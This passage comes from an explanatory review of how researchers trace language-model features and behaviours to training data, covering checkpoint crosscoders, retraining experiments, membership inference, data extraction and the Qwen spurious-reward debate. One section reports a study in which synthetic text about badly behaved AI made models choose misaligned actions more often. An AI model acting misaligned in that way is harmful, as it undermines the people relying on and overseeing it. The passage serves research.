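Here $\mathbf{e}_i^t$ holds the encoder's weights, $c_i$ and $\mathbf{b}^t$ are constants, and $\sigma$ sets weak activities to zero. Feature $i$ has one activity for the token but a separate direction $\mathbf{d}_i^t$ at each checkpoint.

Training penalises the product $f_i\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^t\rVert$, summed over features and checkpoints. If a feature doesn't help rebuild the activations at checkpoint $t$, the penalty shrinks its direction $\mathbf{d}_i^t$ to almost zero, so the length of $\mathbf{d}_i^t$ measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. For example, if the LaTeX bracket feature has a length near zero up to step 512, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 1.0 from step 3,000 onwards, it formed between steps 512 and 3,000.

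### When features form

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models. They used a middle layer of each model and 32 of its 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. To check whether the length of a feature's direction is a fair measure, they trained a linear probe for each of 6,144 features at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

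Some features already existed in the randomly initialised network and faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run. Until then, the models seem to have learned mainly how often single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens occur. The directions of most features turned by nearly 90 degrees around the same step, then rotated only slowly.

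More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in peak time. The order was clearer in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk".

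In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token emerged around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Chen and colleagues found that induction heads in the small Pythia models form much earlier, within the first 2,000 steps, but the two studies used models of different sizes and measured different things. Ge and colleagues counted features that respond when a particular pair of tokens starts to recur, whereas a head can copy arbitrary tokens without any such specialised feature. A search for the training data behind "induction" would therefore cover quite different parts of the corpus depending on whether it relied on the dates for the features or for the heads.

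Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features that help a model make verbs agree with their subjects. They used Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM (a multilingual model from 2022), each with about 1 billion parameters. For each model, they picked four checkpoints around the points where its accuracy or activations changed most. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

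For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would harm the correct answer at checkpoint $c$. They called this its indirect effect, $\text{IE}_c$, and converted the effects at three checkpoints into shares:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1|+|\text{IE}_2|+|\text{IE}_3|}$$

These are some of the shares for Pythia:

| Feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
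|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The early features mostly recognise particular tokens, and the later ones recognise grammatical classes. Accuracy barely changed between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, but the features that produced it kept changing. The text from which the model first learned agreement may therefore have shaped features that the finished model hardly uses.

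BLOOM's features also became more general. After 6 billion tokens of training, it had a feature for the main verb that responded only to English text. Features for different languages later merged, and by 341 billion tokens the languages shared many of their most important agreement features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them than English, French, Spanish and Portuguese did.

These effects show how a feature influences answers, not where in the training text it came from. Bayazit and colleagues estimated them with gradients instead of removing each feature. They also warn that their labels are partly subjective and that features from early checkpoints are hard to interpret.

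### Answers can misdate what a model has learned

Many studies date an ability by when the model starts to give correct answers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show that this can be too late. A model scores each possible next token $v$ by taking the dot product of its last activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ with a vector $\mathbf{w}_v$ for that token. The table of all these token vectors is the unembedding matrix, or readout, and the model has to learn it too. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

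$$\Delta \ell_v = \Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_v + \mathbf{h}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}_v + \Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}_v$$

The answer can improve because the activations changed, because the readout changed, or both. Outputs alone cannot separate these causes.

One test used sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and not "is". At step 512 of training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's answers were still at chance. A researcher who relied on the answers would look for the source in text from after step 512, even though the activations already encoded the subject's number by then.

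To follow the readout itself, they fitted a crosscoder to the token vectors at 32 checkpoints, in three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. In Pythia, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Around the same time, the token vectors came to separate categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. By step 1,000 in the 160-million-parameter model, probes could detect all 35 categories tested. OLMo 2's readout seemed to reorganise at a similar fraction of training, but that result was not statistically significant.

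A probe may also give too late a date for when a model learned a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) compares when the geometry of a concept's representation changes most with when probes improve fastest. The geometric change came first in 11 of 12 tasks for Pythia-410M and in nine of 12 for Pythia-1B.

He and colleagues then trained small models with 31 million parameters on Pythia's first 10 billion tokens, in the original order and from the same initial weights. They changed only how fast the readout learned:

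| Readout learning rate | Step at which the median feature peaked |
|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 |
| Normal | 64 |
| Four times normal | 32 |

The text was identical in all three runs, so it cannot explain the difference in timing. Halving the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, made no difference. Each model was trained only once. The readout makes up about 42% of the parameters at this size, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

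### What the data order adds

None of these three crosscoder studies looked up what a model had trained on just before a feature formed. Most of the work needed only checkpoints and some text to run through them:

| Study | Models | Checkpoints per model | Text used to fit the crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia (2 sizes) | 32 | 800M tokens of SlimPajama, a substitute corpus |
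| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo, BLOOM | 4 | 400M tokens from the model's own corpus, or a substitute for BLOOM |
| He and colleagues | Pythia (3 sizes), OLMo 2 | 32 | None |

The 31-million-parameter runs are the exception, since they repeated the start of Pythia's training and needed its data in the original order.

Data order is most useful for ruling documents out. If a feature has fully formed by step 1,600 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, a researcher can discard every matching document from the remaining 99% of the run.

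A very large number of candidates still remain. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences per step, so about a million sequences separate the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Most features begin to form around the same time, so they share most of their candidates. Features that form later can have even more candidates, because the last two Pythia checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues used are 282 billion tokens apart.

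The text a model trained on just before a feature formed may not be special either. Pythia's corpus was in random order, so one stretch of training contains much the same mixture of text as another. Chen and colleagues could replace repetitive samples from one period with samples from another and still drive the formation of induction heads. Order is likely to be more informative when the data changes abruptly, as it does at the start of mid-training. If a feature appears soon after such a change, the new data may be the cause, although developers often change the learning rate at the same point.

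### Would a second run give the same features?

A second run on the same corpus shows how much of a feature's history depends on chance. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, making 50 runs including the originals. All of them used the Pile, but each new run had different initial weights and a different data order. The training code shuffles documents before joining them, so the documents were also combined into different training sequences.

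On average, the runs were much alike. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and began to improve on multiple-choice tests around step 1,000. Probe results for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, also followed similar paths. Only two runs had unusual accuracy. Both trained models with 410 million parameters and had sudden jumps in the loss during training.

Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between two runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

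$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

On two sets of science questions, $\kappa$ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. With four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two models trained on the same documents choose the same answer only 62.5% of the time.

The same corpus seems to give models similar kinds of information at similar times. Whether it also gives them the same features is still unknown, because the comparison covered answers and probes, not SAE features. A probe can find information about plurals in two models even if one has a single feature for it and the other has five. Fitting a crosscoder to the final checkpoints of all ten runs of one size would be a more direct test. If a feature appeared in only three of the ten, it would depend partly on the random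 seed, and no search of the corpus could fully explain it.

### What retraining can prove

Let $F(D,s)$ be the strength of a feature after training on corpus $D$ with random seed $s$, and let $D'$ be an altered corpus. The effect of the alteration is the difference between two averages over seeds:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_s[F(D,s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[F(D',s)]$$

A correlation cannot establish this difference because a confounder may explain the correlation. In the example of countries and capitals, an experimenter could rule out popularity by adding sentences that pair Mongolia with Ulaanbaatar and removing the same number of other mentions of Mongolia. If edits to the capital then succeed more often across many runs, co-occurrence is a cause.

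Removing 5% of a corpus either shortens the training run or requires other text to fill the gap. An experiment therefore measures the effect of the removed text compared with a particular alternative, and the result depends on which alternative is used.

In an early example from 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI took Pythia models from a checkpoint near the end of training and repeated the last 21 billion tokens, about 7% of the run, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The altered models gave less stereotyped answers on tests of gender bias. This was evidence that pronoun frequency affects the bias, but the researchers examined only the models' answers, not their features.

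### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked inside the models as well. They started from superposition, in which feature directions overlap, and defined the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j\rvert$$

where each $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length one. If $N$ features share $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement among them is at least

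$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}}$$

They trained a toy transformer with 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43, but the features' entanglement averaged about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data had higher entanglement, which fell towards the average as they added more examples of it.

The main experiment used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo design. Clean text came from C4, a filtered web corpus, and toxic text came from the anonymous forum 4chan. Each mixture had the same amount of clean text, plus enough toxic text to make up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and two models with different seeds were trained on each.

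To measure how separable toxicity had become, the researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head, using 8,960 texts that people had rated as toxic or not. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with toxic data also had more heads with high probe accuracy, which matters because the next test adjusted only the 30 best heads.

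That test was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a lower loss means better predictions of ordinary web text:

| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Loss, clean model | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
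| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, and its predictions were also better. The benefit shrank when more than 10% of the data was toxic. Two forms of post-training also reduced toxicity more in models trained on some toxic text.

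This is good evidence that the added text made toxicity easier to control, but weaker evidence about the feature. Li and colleagues conclude that the representation became less entangled, but they measured entanglement only in the toy model. In the language models, they measured probe accuracy and steering. The confidence interval also describes only the variation between heads in one pair of models. Two seeds per mixture are too few to estimate well how much the average would vary between training runs.

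A model with 25% toxic data trained on about 5.6 billion more tokens than the clean model, all from an informal forum, so slang, insults and short replies came with the toxicity. None of the mixtures included the same amount of extra harmless text. Adding an equal amount of text from a well-moderated forum would help separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of forum style and extra data.

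### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Researchers usually test whether text was necessary by deleting it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and Pythia's architecture. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text.

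A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strong filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the specialised documents used in the later stage. A weaker filter treated the pretraining documents the same way but sent flagged documents in the later stage to a classifier, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%.

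The filtered models and an unfiltered control model trained on the same number of tokens, so differences between them were not due to the amount of training. In the weak version, biology documents that the classifier had judged harmless replaced the removed ones, which kept the amount of science similar. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

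The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. Those methods suppress knowledge that the model already has, and a little training can bring it back. The difference suggests that the filtered models never acquired most of the knowledge, which testing the models' answers alone could not have shown.

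The result applies to a broad class of text, not to particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and their strong filter deleted many documents that the classifier would have kept. If the removed pretraining documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, 140 times as many as the later training supplied.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, so the circuits for reading and combining facts about biology seem to have formed from other text. O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly so that others could study how filtering changes internal mechanisms. Comparing features in the filtered and unfiltered versions would be a useful next step, since both have already been trained.

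### Text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from descriptions of AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

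The experiment shows that pretraining text about AI can affect how a model behaves after post-training. The effect of ordinary web text is less certain, because the added documents were synthetic and more concentrated than most writing about AI. The experiment also measured the models' choices and not their features, so it leaves open whether the added text changed how the models represent themselves or taught them which answer usually follows a question about an AI's behaviour.

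### What a retraining run costs

The computation needed to train a transformer is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to calculate the gradients. The table applies this formula to pretraining runs of different sizes:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Compared with Olmo 3 32B | Reported time |
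|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout experiment | 31M | 10B | $1.9\times10^{18}$ | 1/570,000 | Not given |
| Toxic-data experiment | 1B | up to 25.7B | $1.5\times10^{20}$ | 1/7,000 | Under 12 hours on 16 H100s |
| Smallest Olmicro | 275M | 423B | $7.0\times10^{20}$ | 1/1,500 | About a day on 8 B300s |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9B | 550B | $2.3\times10^{22}$ | 1/46 | Not given |
| Largest Olmicro | 2.7B | 5.07T | $8.2\times10^{22}$ | 1/13 | About a week on 128 B300s |
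| Olmo 3 | 32B | 5.5T | $1.1\times10^{24}$ | 1 | 56 days on 1,024 H100s, with post-training |

The H100 and B300 are Nvidia processors. At $2 per H100-hour, the rate used in the $2.75 million estimate for Olmo 3 Think, each model in the toxic-data experiment cost less than $400. All twelve cost less than $5,000, so many university groups could afford to train ten models per mixture, each with a different random seed. Ten full runs of the 32-billion-parameter model, five with a set of documents and five without, would cost about $27 million.

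The computation needed for training depends as much on the number of tokens as on the size of the model. Ai2's largest Olmicro model has less than half as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models but took over three times as much computation to train. Researchers can therefore save money by training a large model briefly, as long as the feature they are studying forms early enough.

Researchers can also branch from a checkpoint, which takes less computation than repeating the full run. They load the weights and the optimiser's saved state, then continue training twice, once on the original data and once on altered data. Repeating steps 1,000 to 5,000 of a Pythia model's training takes less than 3% of the full run's computation and covers the period in which features for the previous token emerged. Repeating one 100-billion-token mid-training run of Olmo 3 32B would take about 2% of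 the computation used for pretraining and cost very roughly $50,000.

Branching from a checkpoint works well for testing what a late stage of training added, but it cannot undo what the model learned before the branch. If a researcher deletes legal documents from the last tenth of a run and a feature for contracts survives, the earlier legal documents may have been enough to create it. A small effect is also hard to interpret late in training, because the learning rate is usually low and any text changes the weights less. The test is most convincing when it starts before the feature exists, so the researcher needs closely spaced checkpoints to find when the feature first appears.

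### From 1 billion to 32 billion parameters

Small runs are a good guide to some properties of larger ones. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. But an average over many tests can rise smoothly while individual features appear, split or vanish. In the readout study, many features of Pythia's 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models peaked early and then decayed, while nearly all features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model persisted. These proportions also depend on the crosscoder's settings, so model size may explain only part of the difference.

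The effect of toxic training text could well change with model size. When features greatly outnumber a model's $M$ dimensions, the minimum entanglement between features is close to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so a model four times as wide can have half as much. A 32-billion-parameter model may already represent toxicity clearly enough that extra toxic examples make little difference.

Li and colleagues increased the number of toxic examples and their share of the data together, so their results don't show which of the two a feature depends on. Their most toxic mixture contained about 5.6 billion tokens from 4chan, which would be only 0.1% of a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens. A corpus that large may contain plenty of toxic text even after filtering if the number matters, but far too little if the share matters. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on ten times as much clean text, first with the same number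 of toxic tokens and then with the same share, would show which one matters.

Most of the replay evidence also comes from one corpus, the Pile. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), another study of Pythia at two sizes, leaves open whether its timings hold for other corpora, architectures or scales. If a feature's source is found in a 1-billion-parameter model, that source is still a hypothesis for a 32-billion-parameter model. Researchers can test part of the hypothesis by branching the larger model's training run shortly before the feature forms, if the developer has released a checkpoint from that point.

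## How much can be learned without the data?

Most interpretability researchers never look at their model's training data, and many have no access to it. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, and a group at Fudan University released 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neither Google nor Meta has published the pretraining text of these models. Since so many researchers work without the training data, the argument for requiring it depends on particular questions that they cannot answer without it.

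### The case against the requirement

Experiments on a circuit need the model's weights and suitable prompts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, collected six published circuit analyses of models ranging from GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B. Only one of the models, Pythia-160M, has public training data. They had Claude Opus 4.1 work out again what each component does, starting from 20 prompts per task. Claude could read attention patterns, translate activations into likely next words, and swap activations between prompts. Its explanations were competitive with the human experts', and none of its tools required training data.

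Training text can affect a model's behaviour only by changing its weights, so anyone with the weights already has everything that determines what the model computes. If two runs on different corpora ended with identical weights, the two models would have the same circuits and give the same answers, and no experiment on them could show which corpus either was trained on.

Questions about a feature's origin are harder to answer without the training data, but many of them don't require the corpus of a released model. A researcher who wants to know what kind of text produces a feature can train a small model on text she chooses, as Li and colleagues did with the forum 4chan. She can also fine-tune an open-weight model on her own examples and trace the resulting changes to them, as Habibi and colleagues did with refusals in Llama.

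Insisting on open data would also limit which features researchers can find. Most fully open models are smaller or weaker than the best open-weight ones, and some features may appear only in more capable models.

Ai2 argues the opposite in *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026). It says trust depends on independent researchers being able to examine the evidence "rather than relying solely on a developer's assurances". It lists studies of drug names, knowledge cutoffs, paraphrased test questions in the training data, and bias in clinical uses of Olmo, and claims that "a fully open model was essential" in every case.

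That is true of the paraphrased questions, because finding them means searching the corpus. It is too strong for the drug names, since Mo and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen2.5. It is partly true of knowledge cutoffs. In 2024, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University estimated models' cutoffs from how well they predicted successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which doesn't require the training corpus. But they needed open pretraining data to explain why some cutoffs were earlier than the developers had stated. In that data, they found that recent web crawls contain a lot of old text.

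The argument from the weights also has a gap. The weights determine how a model responds to every possible text, but researchers can test only some texts, and their choice affects what they conclude.

### Labels from a different corpus

The best-known warning about this is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, published in 2021 by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google. BERT is an early language model trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The researchers took individual neurons and looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most. In one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme, which suggested that the neuron represented that theme. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences shared a different, equally obvious theme. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem.

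"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two reasons why the sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and sentences from one dataset tend to cluster together in BERT's activation space, so the top sentences are likely to come from the same cluster.

This is a serious problem for anyone who labels a closed model's features using a public corpus, but access to the training data does not solve it by itself. BERT had trained on two of the study's four datasets, Wikipedia and the books. A researcher who used only one of those two would have been misled, even though the text came from the model's training data. The remedy is to sample widely, and a published corpus makes that easier because it shows which kinds of text the model was trained on.

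Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem with an attention head in Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had called it a previous-token head after studying it on one type of sentence, which names two people and says that one gives the other something. On 150 examples from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Any other varied collection of text would probably also have shown that the label fit poorly.

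An SAE depends on its text even more, since the text determines which features it finds. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a small Qwen chat model, using the Pile for some and chat conversations for others. They tried to rebuild the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. The SAEs trained on conversations could rebuild it from a few interpretable features, but those trained on the Pile could not. A researcher with only the Pile SAEs might have concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal.

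Google DeepMind trained nearly all of the Gemma Scope SAEs on text from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' pretraining data, while the Fudan group had to use SlimPajama, a public substitute, for Llama. The difference may be small for common features, but it could matter for a feature that responds to text plentiful in Meta's corpus and rare in SlimPajama.

SAEs differ partly for reasons unrelated to their training data. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, using the same text and changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. Training an SAE on the right corpus therefore removes one source of error but leaves others.

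### Inferring the data from the model

A model's weights contain traces of its training text, so outsiders can try to infer what that text was. The most direct approach is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. Most methods check whether the model predicts the document unusually well. Researchers often measure success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the method gives a random training document a higher score than a random unseen one, so guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

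In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested five such methods on the Pythia models and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. Seen and unseen documents are hard to tell apart because a large model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, and unseen documents share many phrases with the training data. Some earlier methods had seemed more successful because the unseen documents in their tests were newer than the training documents, so a method could score well by detecting the date. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried an approach that needs far more computation, training many comparison models on different subsets of the data. In practical settings, its AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

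Pooling evidence from many documents works better. Pratyush Maini and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could tell whether a Pythia model had trained on a whole section of the Pile, with no false positives in their tests. The method requires comparable documents that the model is known not to have trained on, which an outsider may not have. It can test whether a model trained on a newspaper, but not whether it trained on a particular article.

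All three studies could check their results because the models' training data was known. Models like Pythia made it possible to learn how unreliable most membership inference is.

Outsiders have had more success in estimating the overall mix of the data, with a method that uses only the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair, so the order of the merges is a record of which pairs were most common. In 2024, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues turned this record into a set of inequalities. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the tokenizer's training text, and $c_{i,t}(p)$ is how frequent pair $p$ is in that category at step $t$, then the pair $m_t$ that the tokenizer merged at that step must satisfy

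$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,c_{i,t}(m_t) \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\,c_{i,t}(p) \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

Suppose that "th" occurs 25,000 times per million characters in English and 5,000 times in computer code, while two spaces in a row occur 1,000 times in English and 60,000 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, and the text was a mixture of English and code, the share of code $\alpha$ must satisfy

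$$60{,}000\,\alpha + 1{,}000\,(1-\alpha) \;\ge\; 5{,}000\,\alpha + 25{,}000\,(1-\alpha)$$

which means that code made up at least 30% of the text. Tens of thousands of merges narrow the range considerably. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text behind the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code.

However, a tokenizer may have been built from different text than the model was trained on. OLMo 2 borrows its vocabulary from an OpenAI tokenizer, so applying this method to it would give an estimate of OpenAI's data. Merullo and colleagues instead used a model's internal representations to estimate how often words appeared in its training data. Such estimates do come from the model itself, but they are very rough.

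Sometimes a model will recite its training text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to do so by asking it to repeat a single word forever. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they verified by searching public web corpora. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book in 50-token passages, each with a probability of at least 50%. It had memorised very little of most other books they tested.

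When a model has memorised a passage, getting it to recite the passage is almost as good as searching the corpus. Recitation doesn't help with passages the model hasn't memorised, which make up nearly all of the data, and a model's failure to recite a passage doesn't show that the passage was absent from the corpus.

In 2025, John Morris and colleagues tried to recover training data from a model's weights. They compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched public web text for documents that would push the weights in the same direction. A news classifier trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. The method finds text with a similar effect, which need not be the text the developer used. It also requires the weights from before training, which for pretraining are random numbers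 that developers rarely publish.

### When only the developer can search

The developer of a closed model can search its corpus, count words in it and calculate influence scores, as teams at Anthropic and Cohere have done. Their results are evidence about origin, just as results from Olmo are. Outsiders can check the mathematics, repeat the method on another model and look at any documents the developer chooses to show, but they can't verify that the search covered the whole corpus or that the examples are typical.

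Outsiders can partly check one kind of claim by seeing what a model recites. If a developer says that a book was not in the training data and the model recites a chapter of it, the statement is probably false. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a claim such as "this behaviour came mostly from fiction about robots", because any evidence for or against it would be in the corpus.

Developers could let outsiders check their data without publishing it, by offering a search tool that returns only counts or by letting an auditor run queries. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a stronger protocol in which a developer commits to a record of its data and checkpoints, and a verifier repeats parts of the training to see whether the weights match. A scheme like this would help a regulator with a specific question more than a researcher who doesn't yet know what to search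 for.

Lack of access to training data also affects research on other models. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published answer to at least one of their circuit tasks, so its success on that task is weak evidence of skill. They had to infer this from Claude's behaviour because they could not search its training data for the paper containing the answer.

### Why did random rewards improve Qwen?

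A dispute about Alibaba's Qwen models shows how far researchers can get without the data. It concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, and answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

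$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a coin toss decides the rewards, the advantage averages zero for both right and wrong answers, so the changes to the model should cancel out and it should learn nothing.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and even rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse.

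Shao and colleagues suspected that training was bringing out something Qwen had learned in pretraining. One candidate was its habit of reasoning through problems by writing Python code without running the code. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. Prompting the model to write code also raised its accuracy.

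In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move each token's probability before the model writes new answers. The limit is typically 20% of the old value in either direction. Once the probability rises above this range, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones, which bring it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the upper limit is 0.6. For a token at 0.85, it would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward correction never applies. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

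### The charge of contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that what Qwen was already likely to write was the memorised answers. They could not search Alibaba's corpus, so they gave the models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
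| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its ability to complete the problems disappeared on the last two tests in the table, which appeared after the model's release. This is about as strong as evidence of leaked test problems can be without the corpus, because skill at mathematics doesn't let a model guess the exact wording of a question.

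Even with proof that the problems leaked, the gains could have another cause. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as a chain of ten operations on fractions and squares, and trained Qwen on 700 of them. The answers were long decimals that the model rarely got exactly right, so the correct reward was graded by how close the model came. Training with this reward raised accuracy steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems gradually disappeared as the problems grew to ten steps.

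Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause. But besides being new, the new problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they have no wording to interpret and involve awkward decimals, so a habit that helps with competition problems might not help here. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen scored much worse on MATH-500 in its official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to what it could do without that format.

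The Minerva results are also hard to explain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the same Qwen model, found that scores changed most on MATH-500 and Minerva Math after training with spurious rewards. Yet Qwen could complete almost none of the Minerva problems. Either the problems leaked in a form that the completion test does not detect, or something other than leaked problems can produce large gains. A search of Alibaba's training data would probably show which explanation is right.

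*Spurious Rewards Paradox* also studied the model's internals, swapping activations to find the components that retrieve memorised answers. This is ordinary circuit research on an open-weight model, but interpreting the results requires knowing which questions the model had memorised, which the researchers had to infer from its behaviour.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged both explanations. They calculated that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything useful and found that clipping mainly makes its answers less varied. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gets most answers right, which leaves fewer wrong ones to reinforce. The Llama result matters more, since QwQ may share Qwen's training data. But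 Chen and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from MATH-500, the test whose problems had leaked.

### The control with published data

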